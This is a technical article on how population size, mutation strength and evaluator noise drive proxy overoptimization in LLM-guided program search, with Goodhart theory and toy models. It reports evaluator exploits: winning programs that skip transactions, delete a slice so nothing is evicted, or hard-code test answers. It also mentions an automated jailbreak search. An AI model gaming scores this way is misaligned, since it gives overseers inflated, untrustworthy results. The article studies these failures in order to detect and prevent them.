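# How Population Size, Mutation Strength and Evaluator Noise Affect Proxy Overoptimization in Program Search

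## How program search works and how it comes to select exploits

Program search writes software by generating many candidate programs, scoring each one automatically and building new candidates from the high scorers. The idea goes back decades to genetic programming, which produced candidates by changing code at random. In current systems a large language model makes the changes. Google DeepMind's FunSearch found new mathematical constructions this way, and its AlphaEvolve extended the method to algorithms and hardware kernels, the low-level routines that run on a chip. The candidates range from a thirty-line function to an entire coding agent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), the method requires that a program can express the solution and that a computer can run that program safely and score it with a sufficiently reliable metric.

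Program search depends heavily on how reliable its evaluator is. The evaluator is the code, test set or model that scores each candidate, and it usually contains mistakes. The search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so it can keep programs that score highly because of those mistakes.

### One turn of the loop

OpenEvolve, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaEvolve, is a convenient example because several research groups have published their configurations. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes a search for rules that shrink the key-value cache, the intermediate results a language model stores for every token of its prompt. The search loop follows the five steps that *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) describes as common to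 such systems.

1. The engine draws a parent from the archive, the store of earlier programs. Poudel and colleagues gave each stored program a utility *u* = 0.7 × score + 0.3 × recency and drew parents by softmax, which makes the chance of selection proportional to *e*^*u*. High scorers and recent arrivals therefore get more children.
2. The engine assembles a prompt from the parent's full source code and three to five other archived programs that serve as inspiration. It can also include error messages and warnings from earlier evaluations.
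3. The language model replies with an edit, either a diff (a list of lines to replace) or a complete new program. Markers in the source file show which region the model is supposed to change.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. Poudel and colleagues did this in stages to save computing time: a syntax check, a run on a small sample of the benchmark and, for programs that scored at least 45 out of 100 there, a run on a larger sample. In their longest run about 12% of children got through.
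5. The engine compares the child with what the archive already holds, then stores or discards it.

After the last iteration the engine returns the program with the highest score anywhere in the archive.

Program search works well when the evaluator is sound. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that announced the engine, describes a search for a way to pack 26 circles into a unit square that maximizes the sum of their radii. The starting program placed circles in rings and reached a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal arrangement had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid had reached 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimizer and reached 2.634, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve.

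### Islands and MAP-Elites

An engine that always edited its best program would soon be producing variants of a single idea. OpenEvolve uses two devices against this.

The first is to split the population into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A child joins its parent's island. Every so many iterations, the top fraction of each island migrates to the neighbouring islands, but each program can migrate only once. Poudel and colleagues arranged their islands in a ring.

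MAP-Elites determines which programs each island keeps. It sorts programs into categories, called cells, and keeps the best program found so far in each cell. In *RankEvolve*, each island has a *B* × *B* grid of cells, with *B* bins for code length and *B* bins for edit distance from the rest of the population. Ten bins per axis would give 100 cells per island, so five islands could hold up to 500 programs.

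A new program *p* takes its cell *c* if the cell is empty or if the evaluator scores *p* higher than the cell's current program, *A*[*c*], so that *f*(*p*) > *f*(*A*[*c*]). Otherwise, the cell stays unchanged. *GAE* (2026) points out that the sum of the scores over all occupied cells therefore can never fall, though this guarantee applies only to the evaluator's score, *f*.

Under this rule, a program with a poor score can survive for a long time because nothing better has landed in its cell. It is a stepping stone if its value lies in what its descendants may become. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that OpenEvolve draws both parents and the inspiration programs in the prompt from the grid, so the model may copy ideas from a program other than the parent.

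### Proxy score, true score and exploits

The proxy score is the number the search uses to select programs. The true score is how well a program does its intended job. Nobody can measure the true score directly, so people estimate it with a held-out test, an evaluation that was not used to select programs or to give the model feedback. Proxy overoptimization is selection that raises the proxy score while the true score stops improving or falls. An evaluator exploit is a program that gets its high score from a repeatable flaw in the evaluator.

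Suppose the task is to write a fast sorting function. The evaluator runs each candidate on twenty lists of numbers, checks that every output is in ascending order and gives faster candidates more points. It never compares the output with the input. A candidate that always returns an empty list passes, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and it finishes almost instantly. It therefore gets a higher proxy score than any real sorting function, although its true score is zero. It would fail a held-out test that compared its outputs with those of a trusted sorting routine.

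Real exploits can be just as simple. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on a transaction-scheduling task. The score was 10⁶ / (1 + makespan), where makespan is the total time the schedule takes. The evaluator rejected schedules that repeated a transaction but never checked that all 100 were there. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99, which cut the makespan to 46 and gave a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program, which scheduled every transaction, had a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's winner is arguably more worrying. It dropped about 45 transactions from one of three workloads and scored 4,973, close enough to EvoX's score that the gain could easily pass for a real improvement.

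Poudel and colleagues found an exploit that looks like a typing slip. Their candidate programs had to pick the *k* most useful tokens in the model's cache and discard the rest. One edit removed the five characters `[-k:]` from the end of a line, so the function returned every token. With nothing discarded, the model scored 95.6 on the benchmark, against 95.7 with no compression. Two separate runs ended with such a program as the winner. When the team restored the missing characters, the two winners scored 68.2 and 27.0.

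In a longer run of 1,500 iterations, the best candidate at iteration 1,073 was a legitimate program that scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that used the same trick of keeping every token had taken the lead with 95.6. The edit was outside the region that the markers set aside for changes, but the version of OpenEvolve in use did not reject such edits, and its default prompt did not mention the markers.

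Some exploits take more ingenuity. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, calls them a frequent failure pattern. One user described a program that created a new list type and changed the meaning of its length.

The loop also spreads an exploit once it finds one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that an exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and pass its trick to its children, making further search pointless. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

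The same paper reports how often a run ends this way, based on an audit of whether each run's best program had actually done the work. The best program failed the audit in 3 of 120 runs on transaction scheduling and in 22 of 120 on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language-model servers. It failed in none of the runs on two geometry tasks, whose evaluators validate what the program produces. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the edits instead of GPT-5 mini, none of the 118 best transaction-scheduling programs that were checked used the loophole, although it was still open. So a flaw in the evaluator makes an exploit possible, but the rest of the setup affects how often a search finds it.

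Overoptimization can also happen without a loophole this crude. Lin and colleagues evolved programs that rank search results, selecting on 60% of the questions in each of twelve datasets and holding back the rest. On average, the held-out score rose from 0.257 for the starting program to 0.346. But on AoPS, a set of theorem-based questions, the held-out score fell from 0.130 to 0.087 while the score used for selection rose from 0.057 to 0.080. This fits the definition of overoptimization, though it is only one dataset out of twelve and the scores are averages of only three runs.

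### Four quantities called "population size"

People use "population size" for at least four numbers: the programs kept as possible parents, the children produced per generation, the independent runs, and the total candidates generated. These numbers can differ widely in published configurations. The middle column below comes from the sample configuration on OpenEvolve's project page.

| Quantity | Oved and colleagues | OpenEvolve sample | Poudel and colleagues, longest run |
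|---|---|---|---|
| Most programs held as possible parents | 40 | 500 | 600 |
| Children per iteration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Iterations per run | 200 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Independent runs | 40 per strategy and task | 1 | 3 started, 1 finished |
| Total candidates | 8,000 per strategy and task | 1,000 | 1,500 in the finished run |

In the Oved column, one 40 is the maximum size of OpenEvolve's population, and the other is the number of independent runs of each search. With *k* independent runs of *t* iterations each, a team generates *k* × *t* candidates and reports the one with the highest score.

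The number of children per generation matters more in classical evolutionary algorithms, which produce a batch of children from a pool of parents before selecting again. Theorists write λ for the batch size and μ for the pool size. OpenEvolve adds children one at a time, though it can evaluate several in parallel.

The term "population size" is clearest when it refers only to the number of programs held as possible parents. The configured number is a ceiling, which a search may not reach. In their shorter runs, Poudel and colleagues allowed 200 programs but ran just 100 iterations, so the search could hardly have reached that limit, and doubling it would probably have changed nothing. The limit can also apply either to each island or to all of them together. The pseudocode from Poudel and colleagues caps each island separately, whereas *RankEvolve* divides one population among the islands.

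Searches that generate the same total number of candidates can also use very different numbers of tokens. In their token paper, Oved and colleagues found that an OpenEvolve proposal used about 23,000 tokens on average, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program written from the task description alone. OpenEvolve uses more because its prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive.

### Mutation strength and evaluator noise

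Mutation strength is how far a proposed program departs from its parent. In a classical algorithm it is often a single number, such as the chance of flipping each bit. A language model's edits are deliberate, as Liang and colleagues stress, and no single setting fixes their size. The sampling temperature, the wording of the prompt and the choice between a diff and a full rewrite all affect it indirectly. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) sorted edits into nine types, from changing one numerical constant to replacing the core algorithm, and found that 67% of edits belonged to two or more types. The size of an edit also doesn't always match the size of its effect on behaviour. Deleting `[-k:]` is a tiny edit, but it turned a compression rule into a program that compresses nothing.

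Evaluator noise is the gap between the score a program receives and the score a perfect evaluator would give it. Part of the gap is persistent error, which recurs every time the same program is scored, and part is transient noise, which changes between scorings and averages out over repeats. The missing check in the transaction scheduler causes persistent error. That evaluator also has transient noise because it draws one random workload per evaluation, so Oved and colleagues rescored each run's best program before comparing strategies. Running time is another common source of transient noise. Lin and colleagues measured resource use in tokens rather than running time, because other processes on a shared machine could give the same program different times at different points in a run.

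A search returns an exploit only if an edit produces one, the evaluator and the archive accept it, and no honest program outscores it by the end. The number of candidates, the population size, the size of the edits, the noise in the scores and the archive's rules affect different steps in this process, so anyone setting up a search needs to know how each one changes the chance of returning an exploit.

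## Finding out what kind of error the evaluator makes

Anyone setting up a program search should measure the evaluator's errors before choosing the other settings, because a setting that corrects one kind of error can be useless against another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes two kinds that a Google team encountered while using AlphaEvolve. In one search, the team was designing probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect misuse. The team believes that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because training a probe involves chance and some random seeds happened to suit the metric. It then ran several seeds in each evaluation to address this.

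The other search looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. Running more seeds would not have helped, because the evaluator would have counted every crash as a success. The team changed the metric so that a missing response counted as a failure.

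### The three parts of a score

The proxy score *M* that a program receives at one scoring is a sum of three parts:

*M* = *T* + *b* + *ε*

*T* is the true score, *b* is the persistent error and *ε* is the transient noise, which averages to zero over many scorings. If *ε* has standard deviation *e*, averaging *r* independent scorings reduces the noise's standard deviation to *e*/√*r* but leaves *T* and *b* unchanged.

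Suppose an honest program has a true score of 70, an exploit has a true score of 0 and a persistent error of 90, and the noise *e* is 8 points. Scoring each program 16 times and averaging the results cuts the noise to 2 points. The exploit still averages about 90, and its 20-point lead is more certain.

Persistent error affects the search only where it differs between programs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Overrating every program by ten points will therefore mislead people who read the scores but won't change which program wins, whereas overrating one program in a thousand by ten points may well make the wrong program win.

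Some persistent error comes from the choice of test items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from transient noise for tests of language models:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises because a model answers the same question differently on different tries, and averaging over repeated tries reduces it. Data variance arises because questions differ in difficulty, and repeating the same questions does not reduce it. If a model can answer half of all possible true-or-false questions, the number it gets right on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of five, even if it never changes an answer. So a program's score can be inaccurate even if it is the same every time the program is run on those questions.

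A larger test set reduces this kind of error but does not repair a flaw in the scoring itself. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on testing language-model systems before release, also distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as the task set grows, from the bias that a language model can introduce when it acts as judge. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored more highly, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

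### Fixed seeds and reused test sets

The error from an easy workload can be transient or persistent, depending on how the evaluator draws its random numbers. If it draws a new workload each time it scores a program, a program that got an easy one will probably lose its advantage the next time. If the seed is fixed, the program gets the same workload every time and keeps the advantage. The error is then just as large, but it is part of *b* instead of *ε*, so it can't be detected by scoring the program again.

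Descendants can also inherit the error. Suppose sorting jobs by their ID numbers happens to produce short schedules on three fixed workloads. Every child that keeps the sorting rule keeps the undeserved points. Reusing a test set has the same effect, which can be large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions, and found final scores 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the loop reused 16 items.

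Google nevertheless recommends fixed seeds to AlphaEvolve users. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises computing the score deterministically, so that the same candidate always gets the same score. Its *Reward hacking prevention* lists fixed seeds and validating the winners on held-out data as defences against evaluator exploits.

A fixed seed makes a surprising score reproducible, so an engineer can investigate it. It also stops a program from getting another chance at a lucky score each time the search proposes it again. If all candidates are scored on the same items, an easy item raises every score and largely cancels out when they are compared. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical language models with about 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores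 that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, study the search for a policy, a rule that chooses actions in a random environment. They draw the random numbers for a set of scenarios in advance and score every policy on those scenarios, which turns a noisy search into a deterministic one. They prove that with enough scenarios, the estimated value of every policy in the class being searched is close to its real value. When there are only two actions, the number of scenarios required grows polynomially with the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how many different patterns of behaviour its policies can produce.

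That condition is a problem for program search because a language model can write almost any program. The class is therefore enormous, and a handful of seeds is far fewer than the theorem would require. *DemoEvolve* (2026), which evolved the code around a language model that plays the card game Balatro, warns that repeated optimization on a few seeds can exploit opportunities specific to those seeds. Its experiments used three seeds for development and kept two for the final test.

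Google's advice therefore seems sound only if users both fix the seeds and check the winner on held-out data. Fixed seeds make candidates easier to compare, and held-out data shows how much of the winner's score depended on those seeds. If a team fixes three seeds and skips the held-out check, the noise is no longer visible but is just as large. Where computing time allows, a team can compromise by scoring all candidates in a batch on the same seeds and changing the seeds between batches. It would then also need to rescore the stored programs, or the search will compare children with parents that were scored on different seeds.

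Fixing the evaluator's seed also does not control random choices inside the candidate. Google Cloud suggests running each evolved function twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match, which catches what it calls "randomness hacking".

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people select on the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection on an imperfect score.

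The regressional effect occurs because a high score usually reflects both merit and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the true value plus normally distributed noise. If true scores have standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation *e*, with both normal and independent, then a program that scores *d* points above average has an expected true score of

*d* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

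above average. With *s* = *e*, half of its lead is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, but it is fairly benign. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. If every program has the same amount of noise, the correction does not even change the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice.

The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches programs for which the usual relation between proxy and true score no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range. In other cases the relation changes beyond some point, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. The transaction-scheduling task looks like an example of a change in regime, because a shorter makespan means a better schedule only as long as the schedule includes every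 transaction.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate. Testing ordinary candidates reveals little about it. For example, an engineer could check a hundred complete schedules by hand and find that the evaluator had ranked them all correctly, but still not know how it treats an incomplete one.

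These categories do not correspond to transient and persistent error. Luck with a fixed test set is persistent, but its effect is regressional. Repeated scoring reduces only the transient part of the regressional effect.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether harder selection still improves the true score depends largely on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about this. The paper is mainly about training language models on human feedback, but these theorems apply to plain selection. Let the proxy score be *T* + *X*, where *T* is the true score and *X* is the total error, and keep only candidates whose proxy score is above a threshold *t*. The theorems describe how the survivors' average true score changes as *t* rises.

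- With light-tailed error, the average true score of the survivors grows without limit. The theorem requires that the chance of an error above *t* + 1, divided by the chance of an error above *t*, goes to zero as *t* grows. Normal errors satisfy this.
- With heavy-tailed error, the average true score of the survivors returns to the average of all candidates, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random. This requires a slightly stronger property than a heavy tail, and true scores whose own tail is sufficiently lighter.

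Whether survivors need merit depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. With normal error of standard deviation 1, an error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than an error above 4. Getting the whole score from error soon becomes less likely than getting part of it from merit, so survivors need both. If the chance of an error above *x* instead falls as 1/*x*³, an error above 5 is about half as likely as one above 4, and an error above 101 is 97% as likely as one above 100. Once the error is large, an error one point larger is almost as likely, so survivors need no merit.

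*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between proxy and true score among the top fraction *α* of candidates. With normal errors, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as *α* shrinks. With exponentially distributed errors and a true score that has an upper limit, it reaches exactly zero, and further selection neither raises nor lowers the true score. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than that of the true score, it can become negative, so that harder selection lowers the true score. This fits Kwa and colleagues' result that early gains eventually disappear.

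El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. An overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true score justifies selecting the top 14% of candidates but no fewer, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A program search that returns one program out of 1,500 is far more selective, since it takes only the top 0.07%.

Both theorems about thresholds assume that the error is independent of the true score, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice. They give a counterexample in which light-tailed error is not enough. True scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is exact for very good and very bad candidates, but it adds normal error with standard deviation 2 for those with true scores between −1 and 1. Reaching a proxy score of 6 without error takes a true score of 6, which occurs about once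 in a billion draws. A candidate with a true score of 0 reaches 6 with an error of three standard deviations, which occurs about once in 740 draws. Almost every candidate above a high threshold is therefore mediocre. Program search probably violates independence in a similar way, because skipping the work often both creates the error and ruins the true score.

The light-tail theorem also assumes that true scores have no upper limit, but many evaluators cap scores at 100. A cap on the proxy score limits how large an error can get, but it doesn't stop an exploit from reaching the cap. If the scoring formula divides by something a program can push towards zero, a small omission can produce a huge error. Under the transaction-scheduling formula, for example, a schedule that took no time would have scored a million.

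### A toy model with one exploit

In a program search, the evaluator's worst errors often come from a single trick that many candidates can find. An error distribution with a smooth tail describes this case poorly. A simple model can illustrate it, but the model's parts are invented and its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

The search draws *N* independent proposals, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. Each proposal is an exploit with probability *p*. Otherwise it is honest, and its true score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. An exploit fails the real task but has a proxy score of *B* before noise. Every scoring adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation *e*.

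| Symbol | Meaning | How to estimate it in a real search |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a proposal is an exploit | Share of exploits among randomly chosen proposals after someone has read the code |
| *B* | Exploit's proxy score, measured from the honest average | Average over repeated scorings of a known exploit |
| *s* | Spread of honest true scores | Agreement between scores on old and new items |
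| *e* | Spread of transient noise | Variation when the evaluator scores the same program again |

Averaging *r* scorings reduces *e* to *e*/√*r* but doesn't change *p* or *B*. Generating more proposals makes it more likely that at least one is an exploit. How a larger *N* affects the winner depends on how *B* compares with the best honest scores.

In this simplified model, honest programs have no persistent error, there is only one exploit, and proposals inherit nothing from their parents. In a real search, an exploit that becomes a parent makes further exploits more likely, so *p* can rise during the run. A rough simulation can still help with planning. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* simulated a simplified AlphaEvolve run, with one distribution for improvements over the starting program and another for measurement noise, to decide whether to spend more computing time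 on reducing the noise.

### A diagnostic procedure

Diagnosing the evaluator's error takes a short pilot run and three checks. A reasonable sample is twenty or thirty randomly chosen proposals, plus the starting program and the pilot's top scorers. The random proposals matter because the archive contains only programs that have survived selection.

**1. Rescoring the same programs on the same items** gives *e*, from the variation within each program's scores. This takes at least five new scores per program, with no fixed seeds. It excludes the pilot scores, because the top scorers were selected partly through luck in the pilot. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved code-writing pipelines built from small language models, reports that its main scores fell by 5–7% when five-run averages replaced single runs. Its search used 25 problems per generation, so one problem solved by luck added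 four percentage points to a score.

*EvoRank* (2026), a study of evolved ranking systems, also recommends building one candidate by hand at this stage and confirming that it improves the score by more than the noise. If a deliberate improvement is too small for the evaluator to detect, the search will mostly select candidates that scored well by luck.

**2. Rescoring the programs on new items** keeps the scoring code and changes the test questions, workloads or seeds. A program that loses its lead had probably benefited from the old items. The comparison also needs programs that nobody selected for their scores, such as the starting program and the random proposals, to show whether the new items are simply easier or harder. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) illustrates this need. The study searched for reward functions with CMA-ES (an evolutionary method) and with random search,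 then rescored three finalists from each on ten fresh seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose, one from 0.510 to 0.619. Lucky selection could explain the falls, but it does not predict the rises, which may have come from the new seeds.

In a made-up example, repeated scores of the same program have a variance of 4, so *e* = 2. Across honest programs, the five-run averages have a variance of 13.8. Noise contributes 4/5 = 0.8 to that variance, which leaves 13 for differences that persist on those items. The covariance between the averages on old and new items is 9. Only differences that carry over to the new items contribute to the covariance, so it estimates *s*², which gives *s* = 3. The remaining 13 − 9 = 4 is luck with the old items.

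The new set should not be too small. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain but left individual estimates off by about 6 points. They estimated that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

**3. Reading the code of the outliers.** A flaw in the scoring code carries over to new items. A scheduler that skips transactions will skip them on any workload, and the evaluator will reward it each time. In the arithmetic above, such a program would look unusually good, so the example includes only programs that don't exploit scoring flaws. Programs with perfect scores, sudden jumps in score over their parents, or very short running times are worth inspecting. Google Cloud notes that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.

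*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a perfect score that turned out to be an artifact, on 30 tasks that asked for working code that also blocked a security attack. The original agent had scored 46.7 on them. The researchers also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and repeatedly found children that had hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. Their set-up restored the scoring files after every edit, which prevents a program from changing its tests but not from containing answers to tests it has seen. New test items would expose the hard-coding, but a missing check may be found only when someone reads the code.

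Reviewing the evaluator in advance helps but does not replace this step. AlphaEvolve's developers gave users a critique agent that looked for known loopholes before the search began, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that exploits still commonly emerged. An agent can also do some of the reading during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes one that inspects the code of each candidate that passes evaluation.

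Once the reader has found an exploit, the team should add the missing requirement to the evaluator as a hard check. Poudel and colleagues, for example, added a check that the number of tokens a program kept equalled the cache budget. Scores from before and after such a repair are not comparable, so the team should rescore the whole archive before the search draws another parent from it.

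## Choosing how many candidates to generate

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is an exploit, but it also raises the score of the best honest candidate. An exploit wins only if no honest program outscores it, so a larger search is not always riskier. The risk depends on how rare the exploit is, how highly it scores and how much room honest programs have to improve.

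### The chance that an exploit appears

Suppose each proposal is an exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *N* proposals then avoid the exploit with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one exploit appears is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For small *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* candidates uses the exploit is close to 1 − *e*^(−*pN*), so only the product *pN* matters. With *p* = 0.001, the chance is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. A team that generates several times 1/*p* candidates should expect at least one to use the exploit.

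Nobody knows *p* in advance, and a small pilot can easily miss rare exploits. If a team reads *n* random proposals and finds no exploit, it can be fairly confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*, because a larger *p* would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Thirty clean proposals rule out only values of *p* above roughly 10%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean proposals, which is too many to read but feasible to check when a script can test for a known flaw.

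The formula also assumes that proposals are independent. This stops being true once an exploit enters the archive, so the formula is a reasonable guide to when the first exploit appears but a poor guide to how many follow. Suppose the archive holds 40 programs, one of which is an exploit, the search draws parents uniformly, and half of an exploit's children inherit the exploit. Then 1/40 × 1/2 = 1.25% of later proposals will be exploits descended from that program, about twelve times the original 0.1%. Most engines also favour high scorers as parents, which raises the figure further.

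Best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* independent answers and a scorer picks one, lacks this feedback. Wahi points out that it can return only answers the unchanged model could have written, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability in a single draw and the number of draws.

### How far the best honest score rises

Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one score falls below *x*, all *N* scores fall below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^*N*. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1), where φ is the normal density. The expected highest score is therefore

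*m*(*N*) = ∫ *x* *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

This integral has no simple general solution, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that works for *N* from 2 to 100 million:

*m*(*N*) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴

The best of 100 honest candidates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.4 for 100,000.

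A short argument shows why growth is so slow. For any positive *t*, *e*^(*t* *m*(*N*)) is at most the average of *e*^(*t* × highest score), because the exponential curve bends upward. That average is in turn at most *N* times the average of *e*^(*tX*) for a single score *X*, which is *e*^(*t*²/2). Taking logarithms gives *m*(*N*) ≤ (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*/2, and choosing *t* = √(2 ln *N*) gives

*m*(*N*) ≤ √(2 ln *N*)

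*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways of computing *m*(*N*), finds this bound very inaccurate for small samples but useful for seeing diminishing returns. Doubling the bound requires raising *N* to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

Generating more candidates can raise the chance of finding an exploit much faster than it raises the best honest score. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 candidates raises the expected best honest score by less than 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5%. If one proposal in 8,000 is an exploit, the same doubling raises the chance of generating at least one from 39% to 63%.

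Real scores flatten in a similar way as the pool grows. Oved and colleagues had a model write 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. Doubling the pool from 4,000 to 8,000 barely changed the best circle-packing score and raised the best scores on PRISM and transaction scheduling by less than half a percent. The best score rose by 1.37% on the Heilbronn triangle problem, a geometry task, and by 3.63% on Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers. Their evolutionary searches were still improving at the same token budget, so these figures apply only to independent sampling.

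### Selecting parents and the breeder's equation

A program search also selects while it runs, each time it chooses parents. Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of this kind of selection with the breeder's equation, which *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics, derives from a straight-line relation between parents and offspring. Let μ be the population's average score, and suppose that a parent with score *z* has children with an average score of

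μ + *b*(*z* − μ)

Let *S* be the amount by which the selected parents' average exceeds μ. Averaging the line over those parents shows that their children exceed μ by *R* = *bS*. Under the usual assumptions in breeding, the slope *b* equals the heritability *h*², which gives the standard form

*R* = *h*²*S*

Dividing *S* by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, gives the selection intensity *i*, so the equation becomes *R* = *h*²*i*σ. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 25% as parents gives an intensity of 1.27, and keeping the top 5% gives 2.06.

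Many evolutionary algorithms choose parents by tournament, drawing a few programs at random and keeping the highest-scoring one. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, predicted the selection pressure from the statistics of the highest score in a sample. If scores are normally distributed, a tournament of *k* programs has selection intensity *m*(*k*), which is 0.56 for two programs and 1.54 for ten. Enlarging the tournament therefore strengthens selection without generating more candidates.

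In the made-up evaluator from the diagnostic example, true scores had a variance of 9, while luck with the test items and noise in a single scoring each had a variance of 4. Single scores therefore have a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1 points, and 9/17 of a program's lead is real. If children match their parents' true scores on average, keeping the top 25% raises the true average by about 2.8 points, and keeping the top 5% raises it by about 4.5. With a fixed number of parents, the stricter rule requires five times as many candidates for 1.6 times the gain.

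This prediction assumes a straight-line relation between parents' scores and their children's. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that when the relation is curved, two groups of parents with the same average can have children with different averages. An exploit makes the relation far from straight. For example, a group of ten honest parents that all score 60 has the same average as a group of nine honest parents that score 56 and one exploit that scores 96, but only the second group passes on the exploit.

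The equation can also predict the true score if *b* is the slope of the children's true scores on their parents' proxy scores. Harder selection improves the programs while that slope is positive. If the top scorers are mostly exploits, the slope turns negative at the top of the range, and harder selection lowers the average true score even as the average proxy score rises.

Stronger selection also reduces variety in the population. In *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, Cantú-Paz describes how selection intensity predicts the number of steps before a population converges on a single solution. He suggests that the same theory may explain why some algorithms that replace only a small part of the population at each step converge quickly. Engines that add one child at a time are an extreme case, though their islands and grids of cells slow convergence.

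### When the exploit wins in the toy model

The toy model from the previous section combines the discovery of exploits with the rise in honest scores. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is an exploit (*p* = 0.001), the exploit scores four standard deviations above the honest average (*B* = 4, *s* = 1), and scoring has no noise (*e* = 0). Let *q* be the chance that an honest proposal scores above *B*.

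No honest program beats the exploit's score with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)*q*]^*N*. That includes searches in which no exploit appeared at all, which have probability [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]^*N*. Subtracting them leaves the chance that an exploit wins:

[1 − (1 − *p*)*q*]^*N* − [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]^*N*

In the last column of the table, an exploit has a true score of 0, on the assumption that it is worth no more than an average honest proposal.

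| Candidates, *N* | At least one exploit appears | Expected best honest score | Exploit wins | Winner's average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.5 | 9% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 61% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.9 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4.4 | 4% | 4.2 |

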